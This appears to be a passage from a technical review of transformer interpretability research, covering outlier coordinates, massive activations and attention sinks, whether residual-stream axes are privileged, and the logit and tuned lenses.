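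The other change was to softmax, the function that sets attention weights. Ordinary softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, even if no earlier token is relevant to it. The replacement, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

A head can now give every token a low weight. Kaul and colleagues tested both interventions separately on 130-million-parameter models with a single learned scale, and measured kurtosis for the first token and for all later ones:

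| Intervention | GPT-2 style, first token | GPT-2 style, later tokens | Llama style, first token | Llama style, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers on later tokens, while softmax-1 mainly affected the first token. Kaul and colleagues conclude that outliers in the stream and heavy attention to the first token are unrelated and need separate remedies. The Llama-style model fits this conclusion less well, because OrthoAdam had no effect on it until Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax. Adam is clearly an important cause of the outliers, but these results suggest it isn't the only one.

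He, Noci and colleagues reach a similar view in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They tested SOAP, an existing optimiser that also runs Adam in rotated axes but derives the rotation from the gradients instead of drawing it at random. To measure kurtosis, they first compute the typical size of each coordinate over many tokens and then compare those sizes, so their lowest possible score is 1 and their numbers aren't comparable with those above.

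He and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary normalisation. It scored 61.4 with AdamW (the version of Adam most developers use, with weight decay applied separately) and 5.1 with SOAP at the same learning rate. SOAP also gave slightly better perplexity, 14.80 against 15.40. They then designed a block that omits the usual normalisation layers, scales down its own output and controls attention scores by other means. The model with this block scored 12.0 with AdamW and 1.2 with SOAP. At 7 billion parameters, after a short training run with AdamW, the normal design averaged over 600, while theirs peaked below 10 with matching loss. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation layers and an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight separately.

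Developers have begun to move away from Adam for large parts of their models. *ARO* shows that two recent optimisers, Muon and SPlus, can be recast, like SOAP, as running a variant of Adam in rotated axes. Models trained this way should have weaker outliers, and McClendon and colleagues cite an example. In 2025, Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen to avoid privileged bases, and the usual outliers didn't appear. But *ARO* also notes that developers using these optimisers often keep Adam-style updates for the embedding and the output matrix, so a model described as "trained with Muon" may still have axis-dependent updates at the beginning and end of the residual stream.

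### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

A coordinate can be an outlier in two ways. An outlier dimension has unusually large values on most tokens. A massive activation is an even more extreme value that appears at a fixed coordinate but only on a few tokens, often the first. Elhage and colleagues counted any coordinate that exceeded 6 even once, so their count doesn't separate the two.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the first kind in the last layer of eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 passages from Wikipedia through each model and ranked all the values in the last layer by absolute size. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value fell in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand coordinates, and most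 of these were not outliers in earlier layers.

Setting the outlier dimensions to zero lowered Pythia-12B's next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and Qwen-14B's from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Pythia-12B also predicted 11,116 different tokens without its 36 outlier dimensions, compared with 7,504 with them.

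Macocco and colleagues then did the reverse and zeroed everything except the outlier dimensions. Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015. It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept random coordinates instead. Guessing common words is sometimes right because they appear so often in English text.

The outlier dimensions act much like a constant term, raising the logits of common words even when the model correctly predicts a rare one. Macocco and colleagues showed this by splitting each token's logit into the part from the outlier dimensions and the part from the rest. When Pythia-12B correctly predicted "States", its outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as they did when "the" was the prediction. The other 5,084 coordinates outweighed this contribution, so "States" had the higher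 logit.

After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension, but it already predicted common words such as "the", "and" and "of" too often. Many outlier dimensions had appeared by around step 3,000 or 4,000. By step 16,000, removing them lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%. Training seems to move the model's existing tendency to overpredict common words into a few coordinates.

Only five of the eight models follow this pattern clearly. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the logits of the tokens they promote sum to almost zero, and removing these dimensions hardly affects accuracy. Removing them from StableLM-12B does reduce accuracy, but they don't clearly promote particular tokens. Macocco and colleagues mention that Puccetti and colleagues had earlier found the opposite effect in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. BERT tended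 to predict more frequent words after they removed its extreme dimensions.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

McClendon and colleagues trace the study of massive activations to a 2024 paper by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who called a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. These values appear in a few coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops. Sun and colleagues interpreted them as a substitute for bias terms in attention, because models with explicit, learned biases didn't develop them.

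Unusually large coordinates tend to occur together with attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little relevant information. Under ordinary softmax, a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when there is nothing useful to attend to. The head then often puts much of the weight on the first token, the only one visible from every position. Kaul and colleagues tested this explanation by letting all positions attend to the first ten tokens. One of the ten still dominated attention, but it was no longer reliably the first.

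*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the stream. The values persist because blocks only add to the stream, and the blocks in between add 100 to 1,000 times less at those coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks counting attention and MLP blocks separately, the extreme values start at block 4 and end at block 62.

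The MLP block in these models multiplies two linear readings of its input together. In Llama 2 7B, the nonlinear function hardly alters the tokens that spike, so each output coordinate is roughly a quadratic function of the normalised input *x*. For the few coordinates *k* that become massive, a single direction *s* dominates:

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2$$

Here λₖ is a large constant, and doubling the input's value along *s* quadruples the output. The massive coordinates all have nearly the same *s*, so a token that lines up with it makes them all large at once, in almost fixed proportions.

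The first token lines up with *s* because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so each attention block acts on it as a fixed linear map, which pushes it towards *s*. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in the first position, and over 98% of them produced a massive activation in each of the seven models. The same items rarely did so at later positions.

Normalisation then removes most of the difference between these tokens. If one coordinate in a stream of 4,096 has the value 2,000 and the rest are around 1, the root mean square is about 31, so the normalised copy has about 64 at the large coordinate and 0.03 everywhere else. The next attention block would therefore receive nearly identical vectors for two first tokens with completely different meanings. Heads can learn to match this near-constant vector and direct attention there when they don't need it elsewhere.

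In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same constancy in Qwen3-4B. Once the massive activation had formed, the first token's vector kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, even across inputs from different tasks. They suspected that this makes attention less responsive to context, so they masked some of the coordinates with large normalisation gains before attention. In a fine-tuned model, this raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.8% to 54.3%. The improvement is small, but it suggests the model doesn't need the constant at full strength.

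### Disagreements about the cause

The 2026 papers attribute massive activations to different parts of the model and its training. Shi and colleagues point to a single layer whose normalisation gains and MLP weights are both unusually large and act on the same token. This describes where the values first appear, though Sun and colleagues list two such blocks for Qwen2.5 7B. It is less convincing as an explanation of why they appear. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with other blocks in place of the usual MLP, the largest value still reached 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with additional attention blocks, compared with 3,818 in the baseline. The MLP therefore makes massive activations much larger but is not necessary for them to form.

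Sun and colleagues place more emphasis on normalisation. Adding a normalisation step at each block's output reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and a variant that also normalised only queries and keys at the input reduced it to 92. Attention sinks remained about as common, and perplexity improved slightly. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function that acts on each number separately reduced the largest value to 153, but sinks became more common. A model can therefore have attention sinks without massive activations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that massive activations exist because attention needs them, although they may still be the easiest way for a standard model to make a sink.

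Weight decay seems to limit the size of massive activations more than it causes them. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of a massive activation in their 51-million-parameter model was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay coefficient, so cutting λ to a quarter roughly doubles the peak. Without decay, the activation did not peak during the run. Sun and colleagues similarly found that turning weight decay off raised the largest value to 12,275, though attention sinks became less common and perplexity got slightly worse.

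McClendon and colleagues also give an explanation based on gradients, which they take from Chen and colleagues (2026). Many later tokens attend to the first one, so gradients from all of them accumulate there. Normalisation divides these gradients by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a large vector protects the early layers from large updates. When McClendon and colleagues zeroed the large coordinates one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. This effect depends on the size of the whole vector, and the largest coordinate is just one contributor to that size.

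Neither the attention account nor the gradient account requires the large vector to lie along a few stored axes. If we rotated the vector and the weights together, the same heads would still respond to it and the same gradients would still shrink. He et al. derive an identity showing that if the vectors at many tokens become similar, either some coordinates must be much larger than others or the coordinates must be strongly correlated. For example, if every token has the vector (2, 0), one coordinate is large and the other is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, every token has (1.41, 1.41), so the coordinates are equally large and move together. The tokens are just as similar in both cases, but only the first has an outlier coordinate.

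It is therefore reasonable to attribute the large, nearly constant vector to attention, normalisation and the gradients, and its concentration on a few axes to Adam and the per-coordinate gains. This explanation fits most of the evidence. An exception is the GPT-2-style model trained with OrthoAdam and a single learned scale, which still had a first-token kurtosis of 446 even though both of the usual reasons for favouring the stored axes were gone.

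### What an outlier coordinate means

A very large coordinate is easy to find and can strongly affect the output, but most of the evidence suggests that it works as a bias or a default rather than representing a concept. In the models that Macocco and colleagues studied, the last-layer outliers favour common words whatever the context. In the middle layers, massive activations mark a token as the first one or a delimiter, and their values stay nearly the same for every text.

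A few coordinates become unusually large in each model, but chance events early in training determine which ones, so a coordinate's index has little meaning. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the version whose training they followed closely, the final top three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps and remained so until the end. A separate check on ten unrelated passages also gave the same top three each time.

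Several coordinates usually share the role. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of the surviving large coordinates in Pythia-410M reduced the attention on the sink token by at most 0.015, but zeroing the top three together reduced it by 0.08. Someone who tested them only one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

Models can also work without unusually large coordinates. With OrthoAdam, softmax-1 and a single learned scale, Kaul and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a kurtosis of about 3 at every position. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary version, whose kurtosis was 1,657 at the first token and 352 elsewhere.

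## How much meaning ordinary coordinates carry

Unusually large coordinates are rare, so whether the stored axes are a good place to look for meaning depends mostly on the rest.

An ordinary coordinate could be meaningful because it recurs in other models, because it tracks a property people can name, or because it tracks that property and nothing else. These claims need different evidence, and each needs a comparison with random axes, which also look surprisingly meaningful.

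### Why the highest-scoring inputs are weak evidence

A common way to interpret a coordinate is to run many texts through the model and look for a theme among those that give the coordinate its highest values. If the top ten are all about baseball, a researcher might call it a baseball coordinate.

Random directions pass this test too. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) compared the images that produced the highest values for single units in an image-recognition network's last feature layer with those that did so for random weighted sums of the units. Both sets of images looked equally meaningful, and the paper concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

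Suppose a dataset has three clusters of texts, with baseball reports near the point (3, 1), recipes near (1, 3) and tax law near (−2, −2). The texts with the highest values of the first coordinate are all baseball reports. Along an arbitrary direction, (0.6, 0.8), baseball reports have a value of about 2.6, recipes about 3.0 and tax law about −2.8, so the top texts are all recipes. Both sets of top texts have a clear theme, but the theme comes from the clusters in the data. If we remove the baseball reports, the first coordinate will look like a "recipe coordinate", although the model hasn't changed.

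In 2021, researchers found that a coordinate in BERT could appear to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. They traced this illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to the narrow range of possible English sentences that common text collections cover. Weighted sums of coordinates produced the same illusion, so the finding doesn't favor directions over coordinates, but it is a reason to test any interpretation on several datasets.

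A numerical score can pick up differences that people miss when they look at examples. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measures how well the image areas where a unit is active overlap with areas that people have labelled with a concept. Randomly rotating the units' axes significantly reduced this kind of interpretability in both networks tested. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched better than the best combination of units from the rotated version. These results contradict the 2013 conclusion, at least for these two networks. But the units come from convolutional layers whose nonlinear functions already give the axes a special role, as in an MLP block, so the residual stream needs to be tested separately.

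### Matching coordinates across models, brains and labels

De Varda and colleagues ran such a test on 12 language models from six families, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. Three of the models were versions of Mamba, which isn't a transformer but also updates a vector at each token. They measured how well single coordinates of a model matched a set of targets, which were the coordinates of another model, measurements from human brains, or labels for linguistic properties.

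To compare two models, they did the following:

1. They ran the same 627 sentences through both models and averaged the vectors over the tokens of each sentence. Each coordinate then had one value per sentence.
2. On 60% of the sentences, they paired each target coordinate with the source coordinate that correlated with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. They kept these pairs and measured their correlations on another 20% of the sentences. Picking the best of hundreds of coordinates always produces some high correlations by luck, and the new sentences remove that advantage.
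4. They averaged the results over all target coordinates.

In symbols, with *m(j)* for the source coordinate paired with target *j* and σⱼ for the sign of their correlation in step 2, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y}\sigma_j\; r\big(X_{m(j)},\,Y_j\big)$$

They then repeated the procedure with ten random rotations of the source vectors. Rotation preserves all distances and angles between the vectors, so any change in the score comes from the choice of axes. Finally, they used gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score, using the remaining sentences to decide when to stop.

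Extreme values could easily distort such a comparison. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of every sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because the vectors there were often orders of magnitude longer and inflated the results. But they kept every coordinate, including outliers, and several targets could share one source coordinate. A few unusual coordinates could therefore, in principle, account for much of a model's advantage over random axes.

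To compare models, they matched Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 with the stored axes and 0.25 with random ones. The stored axes did better in all 12 pairs, and the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. The *p*-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible for this test with 12 pairs, although the pairs aren't independent because Pythia-160M is in all of them. The second copy of Pythia-160M had the highest score with the stored axes, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs, so the advantage of the stored axes doesn't depend on the two models having the same design.

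The difference is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variance, and one of 0.25 to about 6%.

The brain data came from people who read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen in small volumes of brain called voxels. De Varda and colleagues used the voxels in each person's language areas that responded most reliably when the person saw a sentence again. In the first experiment, with 384 sentences, the score fell from 0.065 with the stored axes to 0.054 with random ones. In the second, with 243 sentences, it fell from 0.071 to 0.052. All 12 models showed the drop in both experiments. These correlations are tiny, partly because the measurements are noisy. Even the selected voxels' responses correlated across sessions at an average of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. The second experiment's result became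 marginal when coordinates could only match voxels with a positive correlation, which de Varda and colleagues attribute to an oddity in the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model.

To test whether coordinates also track properties that people can name, they used five sets of labelled linguistic features:

| Target | Stored axes minus random axes | Models in which stored axes did better | Score with the best rotation |
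|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (12 kinds of error) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Whether a category fits ("caterpillars, and other insects" or "gems") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| How strongly people perceive a word's referent through six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| How pleasant, arousing and controllable it feels | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

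For grammar, the stored axes did better on average on all 12 kinds of error, and the difference was significant for eight. The advantage seemed larger for errors that show in the form of a word, such as those in irregular forms and agreement, than for errors only in sentence structure. Across all targets (models, brains and labels) and four network depths, the average difference was positive in all 32 combinations and significant in 28.

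This is decent evidence that some single coordinates track nameable properties better than random axes do. But the test uses only the best coordinate for each label, so it provides little evidence about the hundreds of others, which may have no clear relation to any listed property.

### Partially canonical axes

De Varda and colleagues call the stored axes "partially canonical." The axes matched the targets better than random axes did, so they are not arbitrary. They are not fully canonical either, because the best rotation improved the match for every model and every target. That improvement was usually much larger than the stored axes' advantage over random ones.

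These two findings are compatible because a single axis normally correlates only weakly with a given feature. If the points in a 768-dimensional space vary equally in all directions, the correlation between a coordinate and a feature is the cosine of the angle between the axis and the feature's direction. This is about 0.04 for a typical random axis and about 0.12 for the best of 768, which means an angle of 83 degrees. Suppose training tilts the nearest stored axis slightly towards the feature, raising the cosine to 0.15. Averaged over hundreds of features, the stored axes would almost always beat random ones. But the nearest axis would still be 81 degrees from the feature, which is almost perpendicular, while a rotation could align an axis with it exactly.

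(Random axes scored 0.25 in the comparison between models, well above 0.12. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so many random axes pick up the same few strong patterns.)

De Varda and colleagues give all three scores as numbers only for the brain results, in a version of the analysis that includes every language voxel. In the first experiment, the scores were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the stored axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the stored axes scored about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation. The gap between the stored axes and the best rotation is larger for other models and for linguistic features.

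De Varda and colleagues fitted a single rotation to all 16 linguistic tasks at once, and no score differed by more than 0.015 from the score with a separate rotation for each task. The best rotation's advantage over the model's stored axes therefore doesn't come from choosing a new rotation each time. However, the tasks involve only 23 target values, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room for 23 well-placed axes. The search also uses the labels, so the result is much like a set of linear probes forced to be perpendicular to each other. Its scores of 0.6 to 0.8 show that the information is available along some direction, but not that the other several hundred axes of the rotated space would mean anything.

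De Varda and colleagues also asked how many coordinates it takes to read out a feature. They fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of all coordinates and penalises the sum of the squared weights. Rotation leaves that sum of squares unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favour solutions that use few coordinates. They then measured the kurtosis of the weights. In every model, it was higher with the stored axes than with random ones, so a few coordinates had more of the total weight than chance would produce. They suggest that this concentration could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test it. They also fitted the regression from outside the model, and the model's own blocks may read the same features with different weights.

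The stored axes gain most of their advantage during training. For five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, de Varda and colleagues compared two copies with different random seeds at 29 points in training. Before training, the difference between stored and random axes averaged 0.003, not distinguishable from zero. It reached 0.014 by the end, with most of the increase after step 30,000 of 143,000. In all but the smallest size, the scores peaked around steps 500 to 2,000, then dropped and partly recovered, while the difference kept growing slowly.

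De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as a possible cause and describe how it could give coordinates meaning, but leave testing this to future work. Different models may learn similar MLP neurons. If a coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few such neurons, its value could reflect what those neurons respond to.

### Nine copies of one model

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Jordan McCann, reports a random rotation between nine copies of Pythia-70m, a model with 512 coordinates. This finding seems hard to reconcile with partially canonical axes.

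McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few directions in a learned dictionary) on one copy and applied it to the others. Reconstruction was scored by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector. Mean scores at seven places in the stream ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, and were negative, or worse than guessing the average, from the output of the third layer onwards.

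McCann then estimated the rotation between two copies by Procrustes alignment. Suppose four tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one copy, and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the other. A quarter turn maps the first set exactly onto the second. With real activations no rotation fits perfectly, so the method looks for the one that leaves the smallest squared error. Write the centred activations of the two copies on the same tokens as matrices *A* and *B*, with one row per token. The solution is

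$$R=\arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert AQ-B\rVert_F^2 = UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where } A^{\top}B=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The second equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch Σ and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the best-fitting rotation (or reflection).

After this step, the dictionary from the first copy reconstructed the others with explained variance between 0.85 and 0.99. The copies share a good deal of structure that is not visible in the stored axes, and a rotation reveals much of it.

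It is less clear how much the rotation recovers, because explained variance is a lenient measure. In a small two-layer model that McCann also trained, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A high score may therefore mostly mean that the overall spread of the points lines up. A stricter test is whether the same dictionary entry becomes active on the same tokens in both copies of Pythia. By this test, the rotation recovers some features well and many others poorly. Without the rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the place in the stream. With it, the average rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of entries had a correlation above 0.5.

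Another result in the preprint is difficult to explain. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different copies and compared, without applying any rotation, the directions they use to rebuild activations. At most places, matching directions had an average cosine between 0.91 and 0.93. If the copies differed by a random rotation, these directions should also have been rotated, and the best match among about 4,000 of them would have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann argues that the rotation affects only the part of the autoencoder that reads the activations, but the directions used for rebuilding lie in the same rotated space. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random directions and training barely moved many of them. Until someone explains the high cosines, they are a reason for caution about the whole set of results.

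### Whether the fitted rotation is random

McCann gives two main pieces of evidence that the fitted rotation *R* is uniformly random. The first is its distance from the identity matrix, which leaves every axis where it is. This averaged 31.99, almost exactly the √(2 × 512) = 32 that one expects from a random rotation. But the distance depends on very little:

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2 = 2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

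Here tr(*R*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Any orthogonal matrix whose diagonal adds up to about zero lies about √(2*d*) from the identity.

If the two copies had learned the same 512 axes in a different order, *R* would be a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A random permutation leaves one item in place on average, so its diagonal sums to about 1 and its distance from the identity is about √(1,024 − 2) = 31.97. The measured distance therefore can't distinguish a random rotation from axes that match perfectly after reordering.

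The second piece of evidence is the eigenvalues of *R*. A rotation in 512 dimensions turns a set of perpendicular planes, each by its own angle, and the eigenvalues give these angles. For random rotations, the angles are spread almost evenly around the circle. McCann used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found practically no difference between the fitted and random rotations (*p* ≈ 1.000).

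This adds less than it appears to, because a random permutation also has almost evenly spread angles. A permutation consists of cycles. For example, coordinate 5 might move to position 90, coordinate 90 to position 412, and coordinate 412 back to position 5. A cycle of length *k* contributes *k* equally spaced angles. A random permutation of 512 items has about seven cycles, so its distribution of angles differs from an even one by at most about 7/512 = 0.014. With a single pair of copies, the test would only detect a gap above roughly 0.06.

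A more general problem is that describing both copies in the same new axes changes the entries of *R* but not its eigenvalues or its distance from the identity. We therefore can't use either to determine how *R* relates to the stored axes, which is the question here.

A third measurement in the preprint does bear on it. McCann searched for the permutation closest to each fitted matrix and found an average distance of 29.6. The table compares this with the distances expected for several kinds of matrix.

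| Kind of matrix | Distance from the identity | Distance from the nearest permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Same axes in the same order | 0 | 0 |
| Same axes in random order | about 32.0 | 0 |
| Same axes in random order with random signs | about 32.0 | about 22.6 |
| Uniformly random rotation | about 32.0 | 29.8 or slightly more |
| Fitted to the copies of Pythia-70m | 31.99 | 29.6 |

This rules out the copies having the same axes in a different order, but their axes could still match slightly. McCann attributes the drop from 32.0 to 29.6 to the search, which always finds some permutation that fits by chance. That explains most of the drop but perhaps not all of it. Even if one could choose the largest entry in every row of a random rotation, the distance would only fall to about 29.8. The remaining difference is tiny and would shrink if the search also allowed sign flips. A few outlier coordinates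 that correspond between the copies could produce it.

Fitting the rotation *R* can make it look more random than it is. The data determine *R* well in directions where the activations vary a lot, but noise largely determines it in directions where they vary little, which makes its entries look random. Procrustes alignment between two models with nothing in common would also return a random-looking matrix.

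The preprint therefore supports only the claim that the axes of separately trained copies are very far from matching, even after reordering, which is weaker than the claim it makes. The slight advantage over random axes that de Varda and colleagues measured is consistent with this. Their comparison of training runs included two copies of the same 70-million-parameter model, and the advantage at the end of training was between 0.009 and 0.017 for all five model sizes.

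### Recurring axes and axes with one meaning

A network can depend on its axes even if no other network shares them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found this in image networks in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a network that classified small images with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinear functions, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, then repeated this layer by layer. The later layers couldn't undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

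Yet separately trained networks didn't learn the same neurons. Brown and colleagues reordered the neurons in pairs of networks to get the best match, and found that making the networks wider hardly improved it. Except among the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs. Giving both networks the same frozen early layers improved the match considerably, and sharing two blocks was enough to get this improvement.

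The residual stream is almost the reverse case. The network doesn't need the stream's stored axes, yet separately trained models agree on them slightly. So we can't argue that these axes must be meaningful because the network needs them, but the lack of need doesn't prove that they are meaningless either.

Even an axis that recurs and tracks a nameable property may track several others. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated kinds of input, such as Hebrew script, legal text and DNA sequences. In the residual stream, this happens because features are spread over many coordinates. Suppose the direction for Hebrew has an entry of 0.3 at coordinate 300 and the direction for DNA has an entry of 0.25. A value of 1.5 at that coordinate could come from the Hebrew feature with a strength of 5, the DNA feature with a strength of 6, or a mixture of these and many others. Telling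 these cases apart requires looking at other coordinates as well.

De Varda and colleagues argue that a coordinate can respond to several things and still track one of them better than a random mixture of all the coordinates would. They therefore reject the occasional inference that polysemanticity proves the stored axes are arbitrary. Their test measures only a coordinate's advantage over such mixtures, so it would give the same result for a coordinate with one meaning and a coordinate with five, provided both matched the target equally well.

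Some researchers have recently argued that single neurons are more interpretable than their mixed responses suggest. De Varda and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata, who wrote in 2026 that networks are "already clean" and that researchers should study their neurons directly. On his account, a neuron's apparently unrelated inputs can be branches of one tree. For example, a response to "iy" grows into a response to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". De Varda and colleagues see their results as complementary to this work, but the work mostly concerns neurons inside MLP blocks, which could be clean even if the residual stream's coordinates are not.

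## Reading a whole vector

A residual-stream vector can be interpretable even if none of its coordinates are. It gets its meaning from its relations to other vectors, such as the embeddings of other tokens or the vectors the model produces for other texts. These relations are lengths, angles and distances, which a rotation preserves.

### Nearest neighbours

To find out what a token embedding represents, one can list the tokens whose embeddings point in the most similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

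$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, listed the nearest neighbours of word vectors, which are stored in a lookup table like token embeddings. They trained one set of vectors to predict the words within five positions of each word. In that set, the nearest neighbours of "hogwarts" were "dumbledore", "hallows", "half-blood", "malfoy" and "snape". In another set, trained on grammatical relations, they were "sunnydale", "collinwood", "calarts", "greendale" and "millfield", mostly names associated with other schools, real or fictional. Both lists make sense, but which words count as similar depends on what the vectors were trained to predict.

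A few huge coordinates can make cosine similarity nearly useless. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate it would be 0. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to three coordinates often dominated the cosine in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. (These are outlier dimensions, which probably lie on single axes mainly because of the optimiser.) The usual correction is to subtract each coordinate's mean over many tokens and divide by its standard deviation.

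A rotation would spread the huge coordinate across several coordinates but leave the angles between vectors just as small. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of what the vectors share, whichever axes are used. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation gives different results in different axes, so the stored coordinates matter for this operation.

Cosine similarity can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for simple linear models that predict from the product of two embedding matrices. Multiplying a coordinate by 3 in the first matrix and dividing it by 3 in the second changes the cosines but not the predictions. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of both raises the cosine to 0.8, while tripling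 the second instead lowers it to −0.8. Some ways of penalising large weights leave this scale undetermined, which makes the cosines arbitrary. Normalising the vectors during training avoids the problem, as does comparing the model's predictions instead.

Normalisation rules out most stretching of this kind in a transformer's residual stream, but folding the final gains into the unembedding matrix still changes the angles between unembedding vectors. Anyone comparing unembedding vectors should therefore say whether they include the gains.

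### The logit lens and the tuned lens

After a few layers, the vector at a token position no longer represents just that token. To see which words it has come to resemble, one can compare it with the unembedding vectors. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate vector:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

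Here *h* is a column, and each row of *W*_U is the unembedding vector of one token. The result is a ranked list of tokens, like a list of nearest neighbours, except that tokens with long unembedding vectors tend to rank higher.

The logit lens treats the vector as if the remaining blocks added nothing. This approximation is reasonable in late layers but poor in early ones, where a concept may lie along a direction that later blocks read but the unembedding doesn't. Suppose an early vector is (0, 2) and the unembedding vector for "spider" is (1, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If a later block adds 1.5 times the second coordinate to the first, the final vector is (3, 2) and the score is 3.

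Belrose and colleagues (2023) designed the tuned lens to correct for such changes. It passes the vector through a learned matrix and adds a learned offset before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer has its own *A* and *b*, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the output from an early layer much better than the logit lens does.

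However, this training can hide the steps that lead to the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compares the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100. For one prompt, the model had to work out that the question was about Mars and then answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 on. In roughly the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the offset *b*, which is the same for every input. A good prediction at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the vector there contains the answer.

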